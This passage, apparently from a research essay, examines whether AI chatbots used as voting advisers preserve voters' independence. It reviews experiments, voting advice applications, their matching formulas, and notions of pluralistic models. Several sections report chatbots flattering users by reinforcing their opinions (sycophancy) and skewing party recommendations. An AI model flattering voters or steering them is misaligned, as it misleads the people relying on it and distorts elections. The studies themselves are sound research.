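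Another result from the trial shows why a comparison group matters. Researching a topic made participants' political views more progressive, by about as much with a search engine as with a chatbot. If the team had tested only chatbots, it could have mistaken this shift for the models' political influence.

In a further trial with 1,711 participants, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what participants learned. Perhaps the instructions had little effect on conversations about facts, or perhaps a knowledge test cannot distinguish a flattering adviser from a candid one. In the second case, a good score would be weak evidence of personal independence.

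### Reasons and confidence without the adviser

*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, reports an experiment that took several of the individual measures. It studied 1,463 Californians before the November 2024 vote on three propositions about the minimum wage, rent control, and penalties for drug and theft offences. Half the participants received the state's official voter guide, and the others received BallotBot, a chatbot that drew its answers from the same guide.

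Participants took a quiz with these sources open. BallotBot made no difference to scores on basic questions, whose answers appeared in the guide's first pages. On questions that required further reading, the guide's readers were right 76% of the time and BallotBot's users about 89%.

The researchers also asked participants how sure they were of each answer, and counted a wrong answer as overconfident if the participant was highly certain of it. On the harder questions, BallotBot's users were about half as likely as the guide's readers to be overconfident. Average confidence did not change, so measuring confidence alone would not have revealed the improvement. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of political conversations with language models, also treats changes in knowledge and changes in confidence as separate outcomes.

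But the chatbot was available during the quiz, and about a third of participants' messages to BallotBot were pasted quiz questions. The scores therefore measure how well a voter and a chatbot do together. When the team tested participants without either source about a week later, the advantage had disappeared. Both groups answered about 66% correctly and were equally prone to misplaced confidence.

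Participants also explained in writing how they intended to vote. GPT-4 scored these explanations from 1 to 10 for clarity, use of evidence and how well they justified the decision. The average score was close to 5 in both groups. Two people also scored a sample of the explanations. They agreed with each other somewhat more than with GPT-4, but GPT-4's scores were not arbitrary.

Some participants returned to their source between the two sessions. Those who reopened BallotBot scored about nine percentage points higher on the later quiz than other BallotBot users, but their explanations were not clearly better. Those who reopened the voter guide wrote better explanations but did no better on the quiz. Because these participants chose to return, they may have differed from the others from the start. If the pattern is real, a chatbot can help a voter answer questions about a proposition without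 making her better at defending her vote, and only her written explanations would reveal this.

A written explanation is still an imperfect test, because a voter can remember an adviser's argument without having weighed it. An interviewer could find out more by raising an objection and asking the voter to answer it.

### Resistance to wrong advice

A voter who checks an adviser's claims and a voter who copies them will usually give the same answers unless the adviser is wrong. To measure the difference, a researcher can plant an error in the advice and compare the results with those of people who answered alone. Suppose 60 of 100 unaided voters know that a proposed tax applies only to large companies, but only 30 of 100 answer correctly after a chatbot tells them that it applies to everyone. The error has then halved the number of correct answers. The researcher should also include correct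 advice, because otherwise a voter who ignores all advice would look independent.

Counting only right and wrong answers misses some effects of bad advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who receive AI advice are less willing to suspend judgment, even when the advice is wrong. A test for voters should therefore allow "I don't know" as an answer, and count it as a loss when a voter who would have given that answer becomes sure of something false.

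In the same research, paying participants for correct answers made them more willing to suspend judgment. Those with access to AI advice also became more accurate and asked for it less often. Voters get no such reward in elections, so an experiment that pays for accuracy may make them look more careful than they are at home. Experimenters also cannot responsibly mislead people about a real proposition just before they vote on it, so they would have to invent a proposition or correct the error immediately afterwards.

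### Shared errors and the spread of opinion

Voters' average scores can improve while their errors become more alike. Suppose a test has 20 factual questions. Without an adviser, 30% of voters get each question wrong, though not the same voters each time. With an adviser, 10% are wrong on sixteen of the questions, but 90% are wrong on the four where the adviser is mistaken. The average error rate falls from 30% to 26%, but the majority, which was right on every question without the adviser, is now wrong on four. The average correlation between two voters' errors rises from zero to about 0.53.

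Luettgau and colleagues' result is compatible with such a change. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, notes that a search engine lists varied sources whereas a chatbot gives one fluent answer. People who search may therefore make more varied mistakes than people who ask the same chatbot, even if both groups learn the same amount on average. The team could check whether chatbot users' errors were concentrated on fewer statements than search users' errors. The comparison is necessary because some questions are hard for everyone, which makes errors cluster even without an adviser.

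One can measure the correlation of errors only on questions with known answers. Forecasting provides many such questions, because the outcomes eventually become known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that research on forecasting by language models has focused on accuracy, although the danger of relying on similar models depends on whether they make the same errors.

The spread of opinion is easier to measure, because measuring it requires no correct answer, but it is harder to interpret. Opinions may converge because voters have learned the same facts or because they have copied the same verdict. They may move apart because voters have thought about their own values or because a chatbot has flattered each of them. A change in spread is therefore a reason to examine the conversations, and interpreting it requires a standard of comparison.

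### Deliberative polls as a standard

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes such a standard from deliberative polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers ask a random, representative sample of citizens for their views on some policies. Participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the policies in small groups, and question experts who disagree with each other. Afterwards, the organisers ask for their views again. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

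Participants in these polls learn about the issues, and their average opinions often shift considerably. Supporters of opposing parties can also move closer together on complex policies, as opposed to symbolic questions of identity. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people can accept this method of changing opinions even if they disagree about which direction opinions should move. They therefore compare the opinion changes that chatbots produce with those in the polls.

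The team used four US polls from 2019 to 2023, with 65 proposals on 12 topics. Half of the topics concerned American policy: taxes, benefits, fossil fuels, alternative energy, ranked-choice voting and the rules for casting a ballot. The others concerned how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should seem human. The team then recruited 4,088 US participants and randomly assigned each to a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1.

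Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with a model, typically for about ten minutes. The rest, the control group, talked to a chatbot about travel. This control mattered because many of the proposals were about chatbots, and using one might itself change a person's views on them. For the policy discussions, the researchers instructed the models only to keep their names secret.

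About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in views with the change in the earlier poll. The two were positively associated for the American policy questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The association also held among supporters of each party and among people who began with similar views. In the travel group, neither association was significant.

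The polls had reduced the standard deviation of opinions by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas it rose by about 0.1 after the conversations. That rise was statistically significant, but its difference from the control group was not quite (p = 0.07), so it may have little to do with the discussions. The distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations.

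The models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed opinions, although participants rated them very differently. For example, participants found DeepSeek's model accurate and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most counts. However, the comparison could easily have missed moderate differences in how the models changed opinions. The researchers tested for differences within each topic, where only about 43 people on average had discussed the policy with any one model.

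### Do similar shifts show that autonomy survived?

Hewitt and colleagues think deliberative polls probably preserve autonomy because participants change their minds mainly by recognising reasons they endorse. They infer that if chatbots change opinions in a similar way, there is some initial reason to think their influence respects autonomy too.

The benchmark compares average opinions, but autonomy depends on how people formed those opinions. A chatbot that invented statistics could shift its users' opinions in the same direction as a poll and would score just as well. Hewitt and colleagues concede that similar results do not imply similar mechanisms, and they do not want developers to train models towards a high score.

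The travel group's results show that chatting with a machine was not enough to produce the match. Slanted conversations about the policies could still explain it, because nobody in that group discussed the policies. A group that read the polls' briefing materials would be a better comparison for detecting slant.

The failure to converge suggests that the process did differ. Participants in a deliberative poll have to listen to people who disagree with them, whereas a chatbot may simply agree. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, as a possible explanation, but they did not test it.

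The standard is also fallible. Somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is free of bias. The polls go out of date, which is why the team left out immigration. All the participants were American, and the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy. A chatbot might do better than a poll by supplying a fact that the poll's participants never heard, but it would score lower as a result. The researchers recommend examining large differences one by one.

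A good score is even weaker evidence of statistical independence. Everyone in a deliberative poll reads the same briefing materials, so a mistake in them can mislead the whole group. A chatbot that perfectly reproduced the polls' opinion changes could pass that mistake on to millions of users.

The match is still some evidence against a slant in the chatbots, because we would have reason to suspect one if they had moved opinions in directions unrelated to those of informed citizens. Adding a knowledge test and later asking participants for their reasons would show much more about whether they had reached their views themselves.

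### Assigning advisers at random

A more direct test of dependence would give each voter an adviser by lot and later ask how she voted. Because chance decides who uses which adviser, the groups should otherwise be alike, apart from random variation. If votes differ between them by more than chance would explain, the choice of adviser caused the difference. The researcher can then calculate what share of the variance in votes the adviser explains:

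share = variance between the advisers' groups / total variance in votes.

The share is zero if it made no difference which of the advisers a voter used, and one if the adviser settled every vote. The test does not require a correct answer, so it works even on questions of value.

Consider a million voters who use five advisers in equal numbers, and suppose the adviser explains 4% of the variance. This would be roughly the case if the proportions voting yes in the five groups were 36%, 43%, 50%, 57% and 64%. Two voters with the same adviser then have a correlation of 0.04. Two voters chosen at random have the same adviser one time in five, and if the advisers' leanings are unrelated, voters with different advisers are uncorrelated. The average correlation is therefore 0.04/5 = 0.008. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the million votes carry as much information as

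1,000,000 / (1 + 999,999 × 0.008) ≈ 125 independent votes.

If all the voters used a single adviser of the same strength, the figure would be 25.

The fall in the effective number from a million to 125 exaggerates the harm when the shift that voters share is too small to overturn the majority. Suppose each adviser is equally likely to raise or lower its users' support for the better option by 10 percentage points, so that the share is again about 4%. If 61% of voters would choose the better option without advice, 51% still choose it even when all five advisers lower support. In an electorate of a million, the majority is then practically always right. If only 53% would choose the better option without advice, the majority is wrong whenever at least four of the five advisers lower support, which happens 19% of the time, although the effective number is close to 125 in both cases.

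Small effects matter in close elections, and measuring them takes many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between the users of two advisers, a researcher would need nearly 10,000 voters for each adviser. She would need fewer if she asked them beforehand how they intended to vote.

The test also needs a group without an adviser. If all the advisers push voters in the same direction, their groups will look alike and the share will be close to zero, even though every user has moved.

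### What existing experiments come closest

No published study appears to report this share. The closest is an experiment by Potter and colleagues, who randomly assigned voters to Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 and had another 240 people write down their political thoughts without a chatbot. Compared with that group, GPT-4 moved participants towards Biden by 2.3 points out of 100, Claude by 1.7 and Llama by 1.5, each with a standard error of about 0.7.

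The differences between the models are well within the margin of error. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the choice of model explained around 0.01% of the variance in participants' leanings, although with only three models and 695 people the true share could be many times larger. The models' shared shift of almost two points was more than twice the largest difference between them. Without a control group, the measure of dependence would therefore have missed most of the influence in this experiment. The experiment also measured the leanings participants reported straight after a short conversation, rather than how they voted.

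Models can differ more when they are instructed to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned participants to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 or Grok 4. Claude was the most persuasive, and the models' ranking was consistent across policy issues. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between three families of older models, but it compared only twelve results. Both papers concern how persuasive models can be when someone wants them to persuade, and an ordinary adviser may never use that ability.

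A test that compares AI advisers with one another could miss a lean they all share. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from three companies during Japan's 2026 Lower House election. For profiles with left-leaning policy views, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party. If real voters with such views followed this advice, an experiment comparing only those five models would show almost no dependence on the adviser, however many votes the models had changed.

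## What do voting advice applications show?

People sought computerised help with voting long before chatbots existed. A voting advice application is a questionnaire tool that matches a voter's answers with the positions of parties or candidates. A single application can reach millions of voters, as an AI adviser can, but its makers, unlike chatbot companies, usually publish the questions, the party positions and the method of calculation.

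### From a paper quiz to millions of users

StemWijzer, the oldest of these tools, appeared in the Netherlands in 1989 as a paper questionnaire and later moved online. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education launched Wahl-O-Mat, which was based on StemWijzer, in 2002. Smartvote, launched in Switzerland in 2003, compares voters with individual candidates as well as parties. Vote Compass, which began in Canada in 2011, also shows users where they stand on a map of the political landscape.

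Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, report that Wahl-O-Mat recorded 14.8 million uses before the 2024 European Parliament election. They divide this by the number of Germans who voted to estimate that 37% of voters used it. The true share is probably lower, because some people fill in the questionnaire more than once and some users do not vote. Dividing by all eligible voters instead gives 24%. Even 24% is several times the share of British voters who had used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the 2026 local elections.

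The users tend to be young, well educated and interested in politics, so the tools mostly reach people who need the least help.

### How the matching works

The details differ, but the procedure usually has five steps:

1. The makers choose a list of policy statements, typically 30 to 40. They look for issues that divide the parties, because a statement that every party supports cannot tell them apart.
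2. They record each party's position on each statement. Wahl-O-Mat uses the parties' own answers. Other tools rely on researchers who read manifestos and public statements.
3. The voter says how far she agrees with each statement and may give extra weight to the ones she cares about most.
4. The program calculates the distance between her answers and each party's positions.
5. It ranks the parties from nearest to furthest, often converting the distances into percentages.

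Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, use a standard formula for the fourth step. If x is the voter's position on an issue, z the party's position and w the weight she gives the issue, then

distance = sum over all issues of w × |x − z|.

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, not its direction. A distance of zero means the voter and the party agree on everything.

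Suppose a questionnaire has three statements, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B | Gap to A | Gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rent increases | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Raise the fuel tax | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Build a nuclear power station | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The voter agrees completely with Party A on rent and fuel but clashes with it over nuclear power. Party B is fairly close to her on everything. Which party the tool recommends depends on how it combines the gaps:

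| Method | Distance to A | Distance to B | Recommended party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gaps | 3 | 4 | A |
| Add the gaps, counting nuclear power twice | 6 | 5 | B |
| Square the gaps, then add them | 9 | 6 | B |

Doubling a weight changes the advice because the voter has given the tool new information about her priorities. Squaring the disagreements changes the advice even though she has said nothing new, because it makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones. Here, the clash over nuclear power outweighs everything else. Neither adding nor squaring is mathematically more correct. Adding suits a voter who will accept a serious disagreement in exchange for agreement elsewhere, and squaring suits one who wants to avoid any party that is far from her on something. The tool's makers choose for her, usually without asking.

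The answer scale also affects the result. Wahl-O-Mat lets users agree, disagree or stay neutral. If the example used those three options, the voter would agree with all three statements. Party A would be two steps away on nuclear power and Party B would be one step away on each of the other two issues, so the parties would tie.

### How much the makers' choices matter

Leaving out a statement can have the same effect as changing the formula. Without the statement on rent, the distance to Party A in the example is still 3, but the distance to Party B falls to 2, so the tool recommends B.

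Real questionnaires have more statements, which makes each one less important, but the choice of statements still matters. In *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (2009), Stefaan Walgrave, Michiel Nuytemans and Koen Pepermans used Belgian voters' answers to a pool of statements to simulate hundreds of thousands of questionnaires, each with a different selection from that pool. The selection considerably affected the advice, and some selections favoured particular parties.

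In *The Design Effects of Voting Advice Applications* (2014), Tom Louwerse and Martin Rosema used data from StemWijzer to recalculate users' results with other ways of measuring the match between users' answers and party positions. Most users would have received different advice under a different method, even though the answers and positions stayed the same.

Two tools can therefore recommend different parties to the same person even if neither is rigged. The disagreement is useful to a voter who tries both, because it shows that her top two parties are close or that the result depends on a choice someone else made.

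### What the design protects

The voter, not the tool, decides whether a rent cap is a good idea and how much rent should matter compared with energy. She can also check the result by finding the answers that separated two parties, disputing a party's recorded position, or changing a weight to see what happens. Both help her defend her choice with her own reasons.

The design also makes users less likely to vote as a block. In the earlier example of 1,001 voters, the adviser gave everyone the same verdict, so its 200 followers all voted the same way. A matching tool matches people with different views to different parties, so even if everyone voted for their match, their votes would still reflect their disagreements.

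All users nevertheless rely on the same statements and recorded positions, so they share any mistakes in them. Suppose the makers record Party B as strongly in favour of a rent cap (5) when it is neutral. For the voter in the example, the distance to B falls from 4 to 2, and B overtakes A. For someone who strongly opposes a rent cap, the gap on this issue grows from 2 to 4. The mistake moves supporters of the cap towards Party B and opponents away from it. These shifts partly cancel out in the party's total vote, but people with similar views are all misled in the same direction.

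A published table of positions makes such a mistake easier to correct, because Party B can see that its position is listed wrongly and has a strong reason to complain. A missing statement is harder to spot, since every published position may be accurate. A party that would have gained from the statement can only argue that the selection was unfair.

The protection of personal independence also has a limit, because the tool takes the voter's answers as given, however little she has thought about them. Jianlong Zhu, who led the German study, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, that people who do not understand ten of Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements end up clicking at random. The program then gives the random answers the same weight as the others. Some of the people Zhu and colleagues interviewed found the tool's explanations overwhelming, and one had only ever looked at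 the percentages.

Some democratic theorists object to the whole model on similar grounds, saying it treats citizens as "policy shoppers" who bring fixed preferences to a market, when citizens ought to discuss and revise their views together. A tool that prompted voters to reconsider their answers would meet this objection but would also have more influence over the values voters are supposed to supply.

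### Effects on turnout, knowledge and vote choice

People who use voting advice applications vote more often and know more about politics than non-users. Most of that difference might exist without the tools, because politically interested people are more likely both to vote and to fill in the questionnaire.

Suppose 80% of interested citizens and 50% of uninterested citizens vote, and the tool has no effect on turnout. If 70% of users but only 30% of non-users are interested, then 71% of users vote, compared with 59% of non-users. A survey would show a gap of 12 percentage points. Researchers can adjust for interest if they have measured it, but not for differences they have not thought of.

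Simon Munzert and Sebastian Ramirez-Ruiz pooled the available research in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* (2021). Across all the studies, using the tools was associated with higher reported turnout and with changes in vote choice. The evidence that they increased knowledge was more modest. The evidence for these effects was much weaker in studies designed to account for self-selection. The common claim that these tools raise turnout therefore depends heavily on comparisons between people who chose to use them and people who did not.

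Researchers usually cannot stop anyone from using a public website, so in a field experiment they invite a random part of their sample to use it and compare everyone they invited with everyone they did not. Some people ignore the invitation and some of the others find the site themselves, so the comparison understates the effect of using the site.

Joëlle Pianzola and colleagues ran such an experiment with Smartvote during the 2011 Swiss federal election, which they describe in *The Impact of Personalized Information on Vote Intention* (2019). Using Smartvote strengthened people's intention to vote for the party they already liked best and increased the number of parties they considered voting for. Both effects are compatible with personal independence, since a voter can consider more parties and still prefer her first choice.

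It is less clear who benefits. Zhu and colleagues, whose sources include field experiments in five European countries, report mixed evidence on whether the effects depend on users' backgrounds.

### A chatbot in place of a questionnaire

Zhu and colleagues studied whether a conversation could help people whom ordinary questionnaires serve badly. In the week before the 2024 European election, they recruited 331 German citizens online to use a chatbot built on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. Participants could first ask anything about the election. They then chose the parties and topics that interested them and responded to up to ten policy statements. The chatbot explained after each response how their view compared with the parties' views, and ranked the parties at the end.

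The researchers gave the model instructions but no database of party positions, so its account of the parties came from its training. The setup therefore lacked two of Wahl-O-Mat's safeguards: party approval of the positions and a published formula for the ranking.

Participants liked the chatbot. They gave a median rating of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked whether they had gained a better understanding of the political landscape. The odds of reporting a larger gain were about twice as high for participants with no more than a high-school education as for those with at least a master's degree. People with a positive attitude towards AI also reported learning more, but they may have either learned more or given the chatbot more credit.

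These results cannot establish what participants learned, because the study had no control group or knowledge test. Only 39% responded to all ten statements, perhaps because everyone received the same payment however long they stayed. The sample was also young and left-leaning, and 88% had already used Wahl-O-Mat.

The ten follow-up interviews give more detail about how people formed their views. One participant said that Wahl-O-Mat only required a click, whereas the chatbot made her ask herself why she was for or against something. Another said that the conversation had not changed their opinion but had helped them see where the parties stood. Participants also said that the chatbot reinforced their opinions more often than it challenged them, which Zhu and colleagues see as a risk of sycophancy. A questionnaire does not carry this risk, because it shows everybody the same statements whatever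 they answered before.

The interviews also included an example of misplaced trust. A participant with a negative attitude towards AI accepted the chatbot's recommendations until the interviewer mentioned that they might be inaccurate, and only then recalled that the chatbot had never disagreed with anything. Few participants questioned the chatbot's claims, although many knew that such systems make mistakes. Participants further to the right were more likely to think that the chatbot favoured certain parties.

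### Better matches, skewed recommendations

Atkinson and Saproza studied the recommendations themselves, using survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Each person had given a position from 1 to 11 on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without any information on age, education or social class, and asked it which party each person should have voted for, given their preferences and priorities.

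The researchers compared Gemini's choice with the person's actual vote and with an "expert model", which applied the distance formula to party positions estimated by political scientists. By that formula, the party Gemini chose was a better match than the actual vote for just over half the sample and a worse match for about 12%. For the rest, Gemini chose the party they had voted for. The average gain was equivalent to moving about one and a half points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance.

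Voters with little interest in politics or little formal education gained the most. Gemini fell short of the best available match by about the same amount at every level of interest and education, but these voters gained more because their actual votes had been further from their stated preferences.

The comparison with actual votes is biased in Gemini's favor, however, because it counts only three issues. Someone who chose a party for its pension policy, its leader or its record in government may look badly matched even though she chose well. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge this and treat the expert model as the fairer comparison, since it used the same answers as Gemini. Gemini and the expert model agreed for just under 70% of the sample.

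In the remaining cases, Gemini usually picked a different party from the expert model, but one on the same side of politics. It recommended the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) to 29% of the sample, compared with about 20% under the expert model. Most of the additional recommendations went to people whom the expert model had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended the far-left Die Linke to 2% of the sample instead of 5%, with most of the difference going to the Social Democrats.

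Because of this pattern, the mismatches would not cancel out in the parties' totals. If a million voters with similar preferences followed Gemini's advice, the AfD would receive roughly 90,000 more votes than under the expert model.

Gemini may have been right in some of these cases, since the experts may have misplaced a party. But anyone can look up where the experts placed the CDU/CSU on immigration and dispute the placement, whereas Atkinson and Saproza could only list possible explanations for Gemini's choices, such as the amount of text about the AfD in its training data or a different view of the parties' positions. The study also covered only one model, and real users would not describe their politics to a chatbot in numbers.

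### The Dutch test of four chatbots

Eight days before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. The authority used statements from StemWijzer and Kieskompas, another Dutch tool, to build voter profiles that fitted particular parties (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that there were 200 profiles for each party in parliament. The authority gave the chatbots these profiles and asked each for its top three parties.

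According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases. One chatbot did so in more than 80%. If the profiles were spread evenly over fifteen parties, an accurate adviser would have put one of these two first in about 13% of cases. The chatbots almost never recommended some other parties, including the Christian Democrats and a farmers' party, even when a profile matched one of them exactly.

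The authority calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect, because one party on each side draws in nearly everyone nearby. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a system that works by predicting text treats a prominent party on the right side of the spectrum as a safe choice. A large left-wing party may be a good guess at how an unknown left-wing person will vote, but it is a poor answer when she has just described her positions and wants to know which party fits them.

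The distortion also varies between countries in ways that are hard to predict, so an audit of a chatbot in one country does not show how it will behave in another. In Germany, Gemini moved left-wing voters towards the larger and more moderate party, while the models that Miyazaki and Hall tested in Japan moved them towards the Communists. In Denmark, *Researchers* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked for voting advice.

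### Which safeguards survive in open conversation?

A chatbot can leave the choice of values to the user, and it can do this better than a questionnaire in that she can raise issues the questionnaire leaves out. She can say that she cares about disabled access to public transport, for example, even though no questionnaire maker has included it. Atkinson and Saproza point out that this removes some of the makers' power over which issues count. But a voter has to know what to raise, and one person in the German study said that most people are too uninformed to know what to ask. For them, a fixed list is a useful prompt. A chatbot may also draw on earlier conversations, so the user can no longer be sure that her stated views alone produced the answer.

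Reliable party positions are harder to carry over to a chatbot. Wahl.Chat, which a team of researchers launched before Germany's 2025 election, relies on party manifestos and tells the user when a party has not addressed a question. Its developers instructed it to report what a party says without presenting it as fact. Michel Schimpf, who led the team, conceded that determined users can still push it towards biased answers. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop a more restrictive chatbot that explains difficult terms in a voting tool using only answers written by researchers. This prevents it from inventing party positions, but also from answering questions the researchers did not foresee.

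The Dutch municipal elections of March 2026 showed what can happen without such preparation. *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026), an exchange between a member of parliament and the interior minister, discusses several voting aids built with language models. Some gave false information or recommended parties that did not exist. The minister wrote that the answers of such tools remain unreliable even under very strict instructions. The maker of one of them, which ran on Claude, took it offline, but no Dutch authority had the power to order this. The minister advised parties that found mistakes to contact the makers themselves. But a party never sees the chatbot conversations it would have to check for mistakes, whereas a questionnaire gives it a single table to check.

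A developer can keep the public formula by having an ordinary program calculate the match instead of the language model. The chatbot would explain the statements and record the voter's answers, and the program would compare those answers with a published table of party positions. Identical answers would then always produce the same ranking, and anybody could check it.

The explanations would still matter. In the version of the example that counts nuclear power twice, the distances are 6 to Party A and 5 to Party B. If the chatbot's account of nuclear power moves the voter's answer from 4 to 3, the distances become 4 and 7, and the recommendation changes from B to A. The formula has worked correctly, and the voter may believe that the result reflects only her own values. If the account was slanted, it may have moved everyone who asked about nuclear power in the same direction.

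Auditors can also test chatbots with a check from the older tools. If someone enters a party's own positions into a questionnaire that uses the distance formula, the distance to that party is zero, so no other party can rank above it. The Dutch authority in effect applied this test to chatbots, and they often failed. Auditors could repeat it before each election, with the same views in different words, and publish the results for each party. To test the explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign voters to either the chatbot or a fixed text that the parties had been able to check, then compare the two groups' questionnaire answers.

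## Does showing several perspectives preserve independence?

A chatbot can set out the positions people hold on an issue, with their reasons, and leave the choice to the voter, whereas voting advice applications match voters with parties. Researchers call a model pluralistic if it can represent a range of human values and opinions, but they use the term in different senses.

### Overton and distributional pluralism

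Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave the definitions that most later work uses. They call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively or the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or significant parts of the population would agree with it. All the reasonable answers to a question make up its Overton window, a term that in political science means the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

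A model has Overton pluralism if its response contains every answer in the window. It has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a stated population would. (Sorensen and colleagues also define steerable pluralism, where the model takes on a perspective that someone specifies.)

Suppose a city is about to vote on its tram line, and 60% of residents support it while 40% oppose it. When residents ask an AI adviser about the vote, it could respond in three ways:

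- **Overview:** "Supporters say the tram would cut traffic and serve districts with few buses. Some would build only the central stretch. Opponents would rather buy more buses, which could start sooner, or keep the city's debt down."
- **Poll report:** "In a recent survey, 60% of residents supported the tram and 40% opposed it."
- **Drawn verdict:** The adviser picks a verdict at random for each user, with a 60% chance of "vote for the tram" and a 40% chance of "vote against it".

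The overview has Overton pluralism if it includes every reasonable position. The drawn verdict has distributional pluralism. Like the overview, the poll report gives everyone the same answer, but it describes how opinion is divided without giving reasons for the positions.

### The overview: reasons for everyone, from one source

An overview of several perspectives supports personal independence because it gives a resident reasons to weigh without giving them a verdict to copy. However, every user gets the same selection of reasons in the same words.

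Suppose building the tram would close the main shopping street for two years, and one in five supporters would turn against the tram if they knew this, but the overview leaves it out. If all residents rely on the overview, the tram wins with 60% of the vote, when it would have lost with 48% had they known about the closure.

An overview can also mention every consideration and still give some much more space than others. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measured this in medical cases where two choices were defensible. With each value weighted by its importance to physicians, the models scored 0.85 out of 1 for mentioning the relevant values, but 0.62 when the score took emphasis into account. If political overviews have the same weakness, checking that every position appears would not detect it.

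### The poll report and the risk of a bandwagon

A resident learns from the poll report what her neighbours think, which can be useful evidence. If the people surveyed met the conditions of Condorcet's theorem, the majority very probably chose the better option. But if she votes for the tram because the majority favours it, she has no reason that concerns the tram itself. She also cannot tell whether they judged independently, as the theorem requires.

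The report can also weaken the evidence it relies on. Suppose one opponent in ten joins the majority each time the adviser publishes a figure. Support rises from 60% to 64%, the next survey reports 64%, and after five rounds support has reached 76%, although nobody has learned anything about trams. The later surveys partly measure the effect of the earlier ones. Some voters may instead back the weaker side, but they too would be responding to the figure.

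### The drawn verdict: separate errors, no new information

The drawn verdict avoids giving everyone the same instruction. If the tram really is the better option, a randomly chosen resident has a competence of 0.6. An ordinary adviser that wrongly tells everyone to oppose the tram then overturns the expected majority once more than a sixth of voters follow it, by the formula 1 − 1/(2p) from the opinion-leader example. If the adviser instead draws a separate verdict for each follower at the public's odds, each follower is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and the expected majority stays at 60% however many people follow.

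The protection is weaker if the adviser has the odds wrong, because the same odds apply to every user. If it recommends the tram to only 45% of users, the expected majority turns against the tram once more than two thirds of voters follow the advice, since (1 − f) × 0.6 + f × 0.45 falls below one half. This still leaves much more room for error than giving everyone the same verdict.

However, the followers' votes add no information. An engineer who would have been right 80% of the time is now right 60% of the time, like a randomly chosen citizen. Someone who would have guessed at random improves from 50% to 60%. On a question where evidence has misled the public and only 40% are right, followers are also right 40% of the time, so the adviser cannot correct the public's mistake. If the odds come from a survey of 1,000 people, the votes of a million followers contain no more information than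 the survey.

Drawing the verdict at random also bypasses the voter's reasons. Two neighbours with identical concerns may receive opposite instructions, and each could defend her vote only by describing the draw. Sorensen and colleagues propose distributional pluralism for uses such as simulating a population or trying out survey questions, not for voting advice, and they note that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

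### How developers build pluralistic models

Ordinary training already makes chatbots produce something like an overview. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2: the base model, which simply continues text, and the chat model, which Meta further trained to be a helpful assistant. Each version answered 434 short, controversial questions five times, and GPT-4 classified the answers as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly took one side, which could change between attempts. The chat model was more consistent and much more likely to present both sides. Training had therefore reduced distributional pluralism (variety across answers) and increased Overton pluralism (several views within one answer). These models are old, but the change shows the trade-off between varied verdicts and one common overview.

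*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that combines several models to widen the range of views. Its developers trained six small "community" models on news and social media from the political left, centre and right. To produce an overview, each community model comments on the question and a larger model summarises the comments. If the system neglects a group, developers can add a community model for it.

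For distributional pluralism, the larger model reads one community's comment at a time and calculates how likely each answer is. The system then averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population:

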